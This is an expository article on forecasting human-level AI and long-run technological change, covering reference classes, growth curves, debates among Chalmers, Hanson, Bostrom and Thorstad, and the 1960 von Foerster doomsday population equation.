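# Forecasting long-run technological change from the history of science

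## The argument and the concepts it uses

Forecasting long-run technological change from the history of science means using the record of past discoveries and inventions to estimate what people will be able to do decades or centuries from now. The record covers roughly four hundred years, from the first telescopes to the present. One much-debated use of it is to forecast whether machines will match or exceed human intelligence, and how soon.

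Human-level AI is AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Transformative machine intelligence is AI that changes work and society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which a system might do while still failing at some things people find easy. Forecasters add their own conditions. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, requires that the machine cost no more than a human doing the same work. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study for the same funder allows a cost up to 10,000 times as high and requires the machine to do the work of only 95 percent of occupations. A machine could meet Muehlhauser's definition years before it met Davidson's, so two forecasts can give different dates even if they agree about the pace of progress.

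In its simplest form, the argument is based on the pace of past progress. In about four centuries, scientists have worked out the laws of motion, the structure of the atom and the mechanism of heredity, and engineers have built engines, vaccines and computers. A machine that thinks as well as a person would break no known law of nature, so a few more centuries of progress at this pace should be enough to build one.

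### Four premises

The conclusion follows only if four things hold:

1. The goal is physically possible.
2. Research continues.
3. Past progress is a guide to future progress.
4. The distance left is not vastly greater than the distances science has already covered.

Physical possibility has the firmest support, and most of that support comes from outside history. Brains are made of ordinary matter and produce general intelligence. In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Sam Harris argues from this fact that if intelligence is information processing in a physical system, some arrangement of matter can do it, because one already does. History adds only that nobody has yet found a barrier. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson warns that this "argument from absence of counterarguments" gets weaker the further ahead one looks. Even if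 human-level AI is possible in principle, humans may not be able to build it. Davidson's central estimate starts with a 10 percent weight on human-level AI being impossible, and his low estimate starts with 20 percent.

Whether research continues depends partly on people and money, so long-run data on population, economic output, and the numbers of scientists and papers are relevant. Harris thinks only a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war could stop improvement for good. Muehlhauser's list of possible disruptions includes societal collapse, but also the much milder possibility that people choose not to continue, for instance because they fear the result. Nick Bostrom makes the related point in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that studies of physical feasibility show at best what will happen if people want it to happen.

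Forecasting from past progress requires extrapolation, which means extending a pattern in past data to dates without data. Economic series, performance curves of single technologies, comparisons of research effort with results, and the record of past forecasts all help to test extrapolation. The main danger is a structural break, a change in the process behind a series that stops its earlier pattern from predicting it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, class trend extrapolation as a "non-causal model", because the forecaster projects the trend without understanding what drives it. They propose testing a trend by imagining that some event the model ignores had gone differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did fairly well on this test because it seemed to them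 to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

The remaining distance is the hardest of the four to measure because there is no agreed unit for it. The direct evidence is how long other declared scientific goals have taken and how far researchers think their own field has come.

### The opposing argument

A sceptic can accept that human-level AI is possible and that research will go on, and still reject the conclusion.

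Progress may be slowing. Research productivity is the rate of progress per researcher or per unit of spending. If it falls, keeping progress steady requires more and more researchers. If productivity halved every 20 years, for example, the number of researchers would have to double every 20 years, and over 300 years it would have to grow more than 32,000-fold, which no human population could supply. Muehlhauser names one mechanism for such a decline, the depletion of "low-hanging fruit": researchers make the easy discoveries first. Slower progress may still add up to a great deal over centuries, but forecasters can no longer estimate how much by extrapolating from the last four hundred years.

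The goal may also differ in kind from most past goals. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which takes a lot of work and money, from insight, which takes new and unexpected ideas. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, at least for projects they are not running themselves. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, will be solved. Predicting AI is harder still, because the Riemann hypothesis is at least clearly stated, whereas nobody can list the insights that AI may still need. A forecaster who extrapolates steady progress therefore has to show that grind will be enough, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skip this step. Their point is a stronger objection to forecasting a particular date than to forecasting a span of centuries, because unforeseen insights have arrived throughout the history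 of science, although none of them was guaranteed.

Finally, the historical record may make science look more successful than it has been, because histories focus on the problems that people solved. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested that he also compare AI with very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Including them makes the record less encouraging.

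### Inside view, outside view and reference class

A story about a school textbook explains most of the terms that forecasting researchers use for this problem. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls assembling a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

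He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done after reaching the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team completed the book eight years later.

The estimate of about two years was an inside view, a forecast made from the particular steps and obstacles of the case. Fox's answer gave an outside view, a forecast made from how similar cases turned out. The other teams were the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. The 40 percent and the seven to ten years were base rates, meaning how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred in that class. Kahneman treats a base rate as an anchor to adjust from, so a team slightly below average should expect a slightly worse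 result than usual. He also calls the close match in his own case a fluke that proves nothing about the method.

Fox's answer was useful because he remembered the failures. If he had counted only finished textbooks, he would have found a failure rate of zero. This error is called selection bias, and it arises because the cases we remember or record differ from those we don't. A list of great scientific achievements has the same problem because it leaves out failures. Davidson tried to correct for this when he compared AI with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. On his optimistic reading, such a field has a 50 percent chance of success within 50 years. On his conservative reading, which allows for the missing failures, it has a 25 percent chance within 100 years.

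People can also dispute which reference class to use. The website Conceptually's *reference class forecasting* page describes a game of "reference class tennis", in which one player puts a project among books, which usually take a year to write, and the other puts it among cookbooks, which take more than five. Such disputes are harder to settle for AI, because nobody has built human-level AI before and every candidate class differs from it in some important way. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, objects that people now apply the term "outside view" to trend extrapolation, loose analogy and plain intuition, and so give these methods a good reputation that was earned by forecasting from proper reference classes. One reviewer of his essay defended the wider use, arguing that looking for patterns does differ from reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo's complaint still applies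 to much reasoning from the history of science, which extrapolates a single curve of economic output or draws an analogy with two past revolutions instead of using a sample of comparable cases like Fox's.

### Four kinds of growth

A forecast that extends a trend depends on the shape of the curve, and a short record is seldom enough to determine that shape. For example, if a measure of technology is 100 in year 0 and 102 in year 1, four well-known curves pass through both points.

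- Linear growth adds the same amount every year, here 2.
- Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, here 2 percent, so every doubling takes equally long, about 35 years.
- Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises with size. Here the rate is about 2 percent when the measure stands at 100 and about 4 percent when it stands at 200. The first doubling takes 25.5 years, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity in year 51.
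- Logistic growth starts out exponentially and levels off at a ceiling, here 1,000.

| Growth | Formula (t = years) | Year 10 | Year 100 | Year 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 + 2t | 120 | 300 | 700 |
| Exponential | 100 × 1.02^t | 122 | 724 | 38,023 |
| Hyperbolic | 5,100 ÷ (51 − t) | 124 | no value after year 51 | no value |
| Logistic | 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.97821^t) | 122 | 501 | 988 |

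After ten years the highest curve is less than 4 percent above the lowest, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. After 300 years the exponential curve is 54 times as high as the linear one, and the hyperbolic curve has no value because it has already passed the date at which it becomes infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a process that follows a hyperbolic curve must stop following it before that date.

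The ceiling of a logistic curve is as hard to see in advance. If the ceiling were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the curve would reach about 695 in year 100, still close to the exponential 724, and only about 8,030 in year 300.

Some famous disagreements come from assuming different shapes. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that people intuitively expect the current rate of change to continue, while the history of technology is exponential. The table shows how much difference it makes if he is right about the shape, and how little evidence the early part of a curve provides that he is. The American historian Henry Adams made a bolder prediction a century earlier. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts that he started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025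 at the latest.

### Ever, within centuries, and in which decade

Three questions about human-level AI require different evidence, though people often treat them as one: whether it will ever exist, whether it will exist within centuries, and in which decade it will arrive.

Harris argues in his talk that any progress at all, however slow, will eventually reach the goal if people keep going. This is a claim about whether the goal will ever be reached, and it gives no date. It also depends on the improvements not shrinking too fast. A machine that gains 10 points in its first year, 5 in its second, 2.5 in its third and so on improves forever but never gains more than 20 points in total, so it never reaches a target further away than that.

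To predict the decade in which a technology will arrive, a forecaster has to know both the pace of progress and the distance left fairly precisely. Armstrong and Sotala found that expert predictions of when AI will arrive commonly differ by fifty years. They argued that such predictions are likely to be poor because experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and the people who make them hardly ever do. Muehlhauser's 70 percent interval in 2016 ran from about 10 to 120 years. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, estimated about a century if engineers manage to copy the workings of a brain in a computer, and two to four centuries if they do not.

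A forecast that a technology will arrive "within centuries" tolerates much larger errors than one that names the decade. If a forecaster expects human-level AI in 40 years and it takes three times as long, it arrives in 120 years, which is far from the predicted decade but still within centuries.

Davidson's method allows a rough comparison of short and long forecasts. He starts with the chance that the first year of research, when the field began in 1956, would have produced human-level AI, and lowers it a little for every year without success. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, then after 64 such years the chance of success within the next m years is m ÷ (363 + m). This gives about 4 percent for 2020 to 2036 and 45 percent over 300 years. First-year chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the ends of Davidson's preferred range, give 1.5 and 9 percent by 2036, and 22 and 65 percent over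 300 years. The high figure is six times the low one for the short period and three times for the long one. These figures assume that human-level AI is possible and make no allowance for growth in the number of researchers or in computing power.

Many forecasters now think that very capable AI may be only years away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, writes in *The Problem* that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Forethought, a research organisation, sees a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Both point to recent progress in machine learning. Davidson deliberately left such evidence out. He asked what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI and that nobody had yet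 succeeded. The answer is a prior, a starting probability that newer evidence raises or lowers.

The probability a forecaster starts with, before considering the latest AI systems, greatly affects the final estimate. When Davidson also counted researchers and computing power, his low, central and high estimates of the probability of human-level AI by 2036 were 1, 8 and 18 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that the latest AI systems are five times as likely to appear in a world where human-level AI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it does not. Multiplying the odds by five raises the three estimates to about 5, 30 and 52 percent. Three people who agree about the latest systems could still disagree this much because they read the earlier history differently.

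## Reasoning from the continuation of science

A forecaster doesn't need a data series to argue that human-level AI is likely to be developed eventually. It seems physically possible, research will probably continue, and a few centuries would give researchers a long time to succeed. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out this reasoning as explicit premises so that critics would have to say which one they reject.

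### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He uses "AI" to mean something close to human-level AI, but he compares it with an average person and judges it only by its behaviour. A machine that did everything a person does would count as AI even if it had no consciousness.

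He then argues in three steps: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He chose long periods to be cautious, while many advocates of the idea expected the whole process to take only decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

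Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as disasters and resource shortages, or motivational, such as people losing interest or actively preventing the work.

After a talk by Chalmers, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that this clause makes the argument empty, because if anything can count as a defeater, the claim is only that AI will come unless something stops it. The published paper defines defeaters more narrowly, as things that stop people from using an ability they have. If human-level AI turns out to be too hard for people to build, they never had the ability, so the first premise is false and no defeater is involved. The clause still makes Chalmers's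 forecast conditional, and anyone who wants an overall probability has to estimate the defeaters separately.

### Possible, or within centuries?

The main support for the first premise is an argument from brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws. He then argues that people will be able to emulate this machine before long, and that an emulated brain would be AI.

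Two of these claims are only about what is possible. Chalmers does not think it is entirely settled that the brain is a machine, but he points out that several well-known critics of AI accept that it is. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that no ordinary computer program can reproduce human thought, but he also thinks that the brain works by quantum processes. Engineers might one day build a device that uses the same processes.

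The timing in Chalmers's argument depends on the claim that people will be able to emulate a brain "before long". He bases this claim on the general progress of science: biologists understand living machines better and better, simulations keep improving, and he sees no sign of a limit. He extrapolates from this history without giving a rate of progress.

Chalmers added rough figures two years later in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answered 26 commentaries on the paper. One commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, had objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time available. Chalmers thought it more than likely that scientists would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for whatever remained of the cells' inner structure and the brain's overall architecture, and a third century for the body and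 its surroundings, which puts the end around 2300. He called these figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science. If every stage took twice as long, the work would end in the late 2500s, which fits "within centuries" only if the phrase is read generously.

His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This again is better evidence that people can do it than of when they will. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and engineers would have to work a million times as fast to match 300 million years of it in 300 years. They may be able to, because they can skip most of what evolution did, but the argument does not establish how much.

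Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a further problem, selection bias. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how easily it evolves would live on one of those planets, so our own existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily. They also pointed out that octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors, which is some evidence that intelligence is not extremely rare. Chalmers agreed about the octopuses but still reduced the argument from evolution to a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

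Emulation has the best argument for reaching human-level AI, but a weaker one for going beyond it. To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers needs an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Emulation may not, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects emulations to help researchers find an extendible method, for instance by running on faster hardware.

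### Hanson's shorter route

The economist Robin Hanson accepted the conclusion but thought that Chalmers had no need of these premises. In his view a simple continuation of historical growth leads to the same place:

1. People have become far better at almost every task since the first humans, because useful innovations accumulate in genes, culture and the environment.
2. Many of these abilities are mental, such as calculating, inferring and summarising. We call teams, cities and nations intelligent when they do well at a wide range of mental tasks, and in this sense civilisation has become much more intelligent.
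3. At many mental tasks, civilisation today is already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse.
4. Growth sped up when people took up farming and again when they took up industry, and it may speed up again.
5. If these trends continue, civilisation will make another advance of that size within a few centuries.

Hanson added that individuals are improving too. IQ scores in rich countries have risen by about three points per decade for roughly a century, a trend called the Flynn effect.

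Chalmers replied that these trends are too slow. Three IQ points per decade add up to 90 points in 300 years. The average person would then score 190 on today's scale, a level that about one person in a billion would reach today if scores followed the usual bell curve that far. That gain would be enough for AI+ but far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse. Cultural growth is more powerful, but by Hanson's account it took 100,000 years to produce an advance of the required size. Producing the same advance in 300 years would require change about 333 times as fast as the average over those 100,000 years, and Chalmers found no argument for such a speed-up in Hanson's commentary. Hanson's case for a speed-up rests on his third and fourth steps together, and therefore on long-run records of growth.

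Hanson's conclusion also depends on counting the abilities of a whole civilisation as intelligence. No single person can make a modern computer from raw materials, but millions of specialists who trade with one another can. Their collective ability could keep growing for centuries without any one person or machine becoming more capable than a person is now. Hanson defends his wider measure by arguing, correctly, that curing diseases and ending poverty depend on what civilisation as a whole can do. But to conclude that a single machine will do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, he must also assume that machines will take over more and more mental work until one system can do nearly all of it. He expects machines to improve faster than human biology, but he is less confident about this.

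The two men were picturing different futures. In a later blog post, *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson imagined the next 300 years holding as much change as the last 100,000, with each generation only somewhat more capable than the one before and no single machine leaping ahead of everything else. He also argued that "soon" means little by itself, because what matters is whether a change comes quickly compared with other changes. If every part of society speeds up together, people may have as many generations to adapt as their ancestors had, but in far fewer years.

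### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) calls the general idea behind such arguments the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

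On this reasoning, the order of research matters less over time. If a government funds one field and neglects another, it changes which capability comes first. But instruments and general knowledge keep improving, so eventually the neglected capability takes very little effort to develop, or somebody reaches it by another route.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too hard for people to develop, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even if they continued other research. He therefore suggests that readers who find the conjecture plausible but too strong look for exceptions to it.

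The conjecture does not imply an arrival date. Suppose that, while research continues, human-level AI has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. It then has an even chance of arriving within 69 years. If the yearly chance is 0.01 percent, it has an even chance of arriving within about 6,900 years. In both cases, arrival becomes practically certain if research continues long enough, so both are equally consistent with the conjecture.

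To predict a date for human-level AI, a forecaster also has to assume that some possible technology could provide it and that research on it will continue, and then estimate how far away it is at the current pace. Whether the first assumption holds depends largely on physics, and the second depends largely on politics and luck. Only the estimate gives a number of years, and it has to be based on evidence about research.

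Bostrom asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible at all, or only that it will come soon. Someone who thinks a technology is too hard to develop in the next 50 years may have no reason to rule it out for the next 10,000.

### Objections to arrival within centuries

Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued from the AI of his day that human-level AI was far off. Chalmers replied that the gap between existing systems and human-level AI might be evidence against its arrival within years, and perhaps within decades, but was little evidence against its arrival within centuries. That is fair, but a large gap is compatible with arrival in 2,000 years as well as in 200.

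In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that people might build superintelligent machines within a century but thinks this less likely than enthusiasts do. His warning about arguing from an absence of counterarguments applies to Chalmers's remark that there seems to be no limit to progress in simulating living things. Nobody has tried to emulate a whole human brain, so nobody has had the chance to meet obstacles that might appear late in the work.

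In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that the argument "proves both too much and too little". He reasons that if superintelligence is likely, it has probably arisen already. Superintelligent beings would run many simulated worlds, so simulated people would outnumber all others, and we are probably among them. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we could build a superintelligence that threatened them.

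Chalmers thinks it more likely that such beings would run millions of simulations at once without watching them, and collect the statistics at the end. Unwatched worlds would pose little danger to their creators, so the creators would have little reason to end them early. Prinz also raises the more ordinary possibility that people will destroy themselves through disease, weapons or environmental damage. Chalmers does not dispute this, because he claims only what will happen if there are no defeaters. Prinz's doubts therefore make arrival less likely but do not refute the conditional claim.

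### Objections to a rapid rise beyond human level

A reader can accept everything up to human-level AI and still reject AI++. Chalmers bases his last step on the proportionality thesis that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves with each generation, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the starting point.

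Chalmers gives some reasons to expect the first pattern. One is that small differences between designers can lead to large differences between their designs. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, for example, and an average person of his time would not have invented anything like it. But Chalmers concedes that the thesis might fail, and in his 2012 reply he wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on it. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it.

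In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and asks what evidence there is that their intelligence will then grow rapidly beyond ours. Many advocates of the hypothesis have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. To achieve it within three decades, intelligence would have to grow by 26 percent a year.

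Some advocates assume much faster growth. In one model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom's later work, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad objects that such strong claims require very strong evidence, and that advocates have offered only suggestive considerations. He adds that fast growth often slows down, and that good ideas usually become harder to find.

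Bostrom had already stated the condition on which the dispute depends, that an explosion happens only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of improving it. Greater intelligence helps to produce further improvements, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Neither Chalmers's example of Turing nor Thorstad's call for stronger evidence measures the two rates for AI. Thorstad's case is persuasive against confidence in a rapid rise, but it doesn't weaken the forecast of human-level AI within centuries or rule out a slow rise afterwards. If their intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, machines that reached human level in 2100 would be a thousand times as intelligent by about 2450.

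Aaronson doubts the comparison with mice itself. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed and memory. If human thinking is above a similar threshold, a superintelligent machine might think thousands of times as fast as we do, but we could still follow its reasoning in slow motion. Chalmers, answering a different critic, argued that even without better algorithms, much faster and much more numerous machines might together come very close to AI++. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of brilliant people on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years (about 158 million seconds). Such a being would change the world just as much whether it differed from us in kind or only in degree.

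### Catastrophe, restraint, loss of interest and hidden difficulty

Human-level AI may also fail to arrive because research stops. A catastrophe could cause this, but only if it stopped research for long enough. Bostrom finds it hard to imagine a collapse that people survive but that leaves them forever unable to rebuild an advanced civilisation. Over the very long run, then, only extinction or something equally final would prevent human-level AI. A temporary collapse could be enough to prevent it within 300 years, because two centuries of rebuilding would take up most of that time.

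Bostrom points out that deliberate restraint would work only if enough people wanted it, it bound every country and every underground group, and later generations kept it up. He was thinking of periods of ten thousand years or more, but a ban of 300 years would be enough to defeat a forecast of "within centuries". When Chalmers discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then get there first. Chalmers still considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind.

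Unlike restraint, loss of interest doesn't have to be enforced. Funders may turn to other problems, or people may find that narrower machines do all the work they want done. But the research becomes cheaper as knowledge and instruments improve, so a small group can take it up again. Loss of interest is therefore more likely to delay human-level AI than to prevent it.

Hidden difficulty would have the same result as a defeater, although it is not one in Chalmers's sense. In Bostrom's view, a long series of hard but feasible steps only takes time. A permanent barrier would require something worse, such as a system so complex and intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. Brains evolved by trial and error, which is some evidence that intelligent systems are not of that kind.

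Even a small annual chance of a lasting halt adds up. If the chance is h each year, the probability of a halt within n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n.

| Chance of a lasting halt each year | Within 100 years | Within 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 78% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% |

Published estimates of extinction risk cover much of this range. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity will not survive the next five centuries at 30 percent. Spread evenly, this is about 0.07 percent a year, or 19 percent over 300 years. He also reports that the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Even odds over a century imply a risk of about 0.7 percent a year, or 88 percent over 300 years. Bostrom warns that scholars who consider the danger severe are more likely to write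 books about it, so published estimates may be too high.

The annual chance may also change over time. Bostrom mentions the view that the next few centuries are unusually dangerous and that a civilisation that survives them, for instance by settling other planets, will be much safer. If the chance were 0.5 percent a year for one century and 0.05 percent for the next two, the probability of a halt within 300 years would be 45 percent, compared with 78 percent if it stayed at 0.5 percent throughout.

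A halt also makes no difference to the forecast if it comes after human-level AI has arrived. Suppose again that human-level AI has a 1 percent chance of arriving in each year of research. Without halts, the probability that it arrives within 300 years is 95 percent. An annual 0.1 percent chance of a lasting halt reduces this to 88 percent, and a 0.5 percent chance reduces it to 66 percent. Hidden difficulty, unlike the risk of a halt, does not accumulate from year to year. If there is a 10 percent chance that people can never build human-level AI, the 88 percent figure falls to 79 percent, and more years of research would not make up the difference.

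### What the argument must borrow from measurement

Without any data about the pace of research, a forecaster can reasonably conclude that human-level AI is probably possible, and that people will probably build it eventually if they keep trying and nothing stops them. Concluding that they will build it within centuries requires an estimate of that pace. The arguments from emulation and evolution are equally consistent with an annual chance of 1 percent and one of 0.01 percent, which give probabilities of 95 percent and 3 percent over 300 years. Chalmers's estimate was a guess of three centuries of neuroscience.

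Measurement can narrow the range, but different versions of the argument require different measurements. Chalmers's version depends on how quickly researchers are approaching a working emulation or some other kind of human-level AI. His step from AI+ to AI++ also depends on how much further progress a given increase in research ability produces. Hanson's version requires change hundreds of times as fast as the average of the last 100,000 years, so it depends on whether growth has sped up in the past and whether it is still speeding up.

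## Long series of population and economic output

Hanson's route to human-level AI depends on whether growth sped up in the past and could speed up again. Nobody has measured technology itself over thousands of years, so researchers use world population and gross world product (the value of all goods and services produced worldwide in a year) as stand-ins.

Population is a reasonable stand-in for economic output in early periods because most people before about 1800 lived close to subsistence. When farmers found a better way to grow wheat, they seldom stayed richer for long. More of their children survived and ate the extra food, so better technology led to more people. In the last century or so, families in most of the world have had fewer children, and better technology has led mainly to higher incomes instead. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020)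 therefore prefers output to population as an indicator of a society's capacity to innovate.

Population and economic output are crude measures of technological change. A forecaster cannot infer from either which tasks machines can do, and a poor country can raise world output for decades by adopting technology that richer countries already have.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a feedback between population and technology in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993):

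1. Everyone has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate.
2. Better technology raises output.
3. Population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence.
4. The larger population has more ideas, and the cycle repeats.

If all four steps hold, the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population. Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back to 1 million BCE and found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year.

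Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. The largest was in the connected continents of Europe, Asia and Africa, followed by those in the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced furthest in the largest population and least in the smallest. Around 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect these regions, their levels of technology ranked as his theory predicts. The Americas had cities and farming, Australians lived by foraging, Tasmanians had fewer tools than mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

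This comparison doesn't depend on guesses about ancient growth rates, which makes it a useful check on the long series. But it has only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

A short equation covers Kremer's feedback and weaker versions of it:

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population or economy, t is time, s sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s · y^B. If B is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth. In Kremer's model B is 1, so the rate doubles whenever size doubles.

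Solving the equation shows that growing from y to 2y takes this long:

(1 − 2^(−B)) ÷ (s · B · y^B)

The next doubling starts from 2y instead of y. That makes the denominator 2^B times as large, so the doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long. If B is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years, the next three take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and the infinite series of doublings takes 200 years in total. If B is 0.55, the first four take 100, 68, 47 and 32 years, and the total is about 315 years.

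If one doubling takes D years, that doubling and all later ones together take D ÷ (1 − 2^(−B)) years. This total is finite for every B above 0, so the curve passes through infinitely many doublings before a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

### Friday 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted such a curve to world population and calculated that it would reach infinity late in 2026. They reasoned that fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off as the bottle fills. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming the dangers of its environment.

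They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed merely to repeat another. They then chose the curve that made the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is world population and t is the date in years. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1.01, almost exactly Kremer's value. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent, a small error for a formula covering two thousand years.

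The predicted date in 2026 had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so naming 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population.

The table compares the formula, evaluated at the start of each year, with United Nations estimates. The last population figure comes from Berliner Zeitung's *Forscher berechneten 1960 den Weltuntergang* (2026), published the day before the predicted doomsday.

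| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The real population was larger than the curve implied for about thirty years, until around 1993. In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, when the formula implied about 1.7 percent. In 1987 the cybernetics scholar Stuart Umpleby listed a check of the forecast titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

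Demographers correctly objected at the start that the population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. But the formula doesn't break this limit until 2025, when about a year and a half remains. The objection proved that the curve had to fail, but not that it would fail thirty years before 2025.

The "doomsday" prediction failed because people had fewer children. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for almost exactly this change, with the birth rate cut to about half and families of just over two children. They imagined a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that critics who treat the doomsday date as a sincere forecast miss this part of the paper.

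That is a fair defence of the three researchers, but it does not justify the extrapolation. The formula has no term for people deciding to have smaller families. It also seemed more precise than it was. The researchers claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30, and forecasters in 1960 to within about 10. These margins cover only the uncertainty in fitting the curve to the data. They leave out the chance that population would stop following the curve, as it later did.

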